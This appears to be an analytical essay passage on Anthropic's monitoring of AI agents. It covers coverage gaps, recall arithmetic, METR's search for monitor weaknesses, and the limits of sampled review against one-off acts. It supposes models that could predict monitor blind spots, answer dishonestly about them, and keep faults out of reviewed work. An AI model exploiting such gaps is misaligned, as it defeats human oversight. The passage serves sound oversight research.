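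Among AI companies, Anthropic has argued most explicitly that the gaps in its own monitoring are tolerable for now. In April the company acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what its monitors do not cover. But when researchers asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, it did not name them. Anthropic concluded that the gaps probably reduce recall, the share of faults caught, by a fixed proportion. For example, if monitors cover 80% of agents' work and catch 90% of the faults there, they catch 72% of all faults, as long as faults are equally common in covered and uncovered work.

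The argument is sound if models have no information about the gaps and cannot discover them by trial and error. Anthropic acknowledges that this is partly security by obscurity. It withheld the details from the public version to keep them out of future training data, and it accepts that a model with the right information would be harder to catch. Asking a model to name weaknesses is also an imperfect test because a model that intended to use them might not answer honestly. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is poor at keeping such secrets. That is plausible, but it has to be shown again for each new model.

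A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The August report received lighter outside scrutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report's text, so the reviewers could not check the report's claims against the records. METR has since agreed to investigate the break-ins with access to records and staff.

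Anthropic's second argument is that a model which misbehaves once will probably do so again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it. If a model has many opportunities to misbehave, with the same small, independent probability each time, the probability that it misbehaves exactly once is at most about 37%. In the remaining cases, it either never misbehaves or does so at least twice.

That calculation is correct but less reassuring than it seems, because the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never misbehaves. If a model averages one bad act, then 58% of the time that it misbehaves at all, it does so exactly once. If it averages 0.1 bad acts, that share rises to 95%. It is safe to assume repetition only for a model that misbehaves often. With an average of five bad acts, a model that misbehaves at all will do so at least twice 97% of the time. Sampled monitoring is therefore well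 suited to finding habits, including the recklessness that Anthropic has seen, but is likely to miss an act that a model commits once.

The known faults escaped mostly because reviewers didn't check the work or didn't spot the problem. So far, none has been explained by a model adapting to review. But this comparison is biased, because people found these cases through missing jobs, another company's disclosure or staff who noticed odd work, and a model that kept its faults out of reviewed work would leave fewer such clues. The evidence supports assuming that review misses a roughly fixed share of faults when a team plans for honest errors and recklessness. It supports that assumption much less for a model that can recognise when it is being checked.
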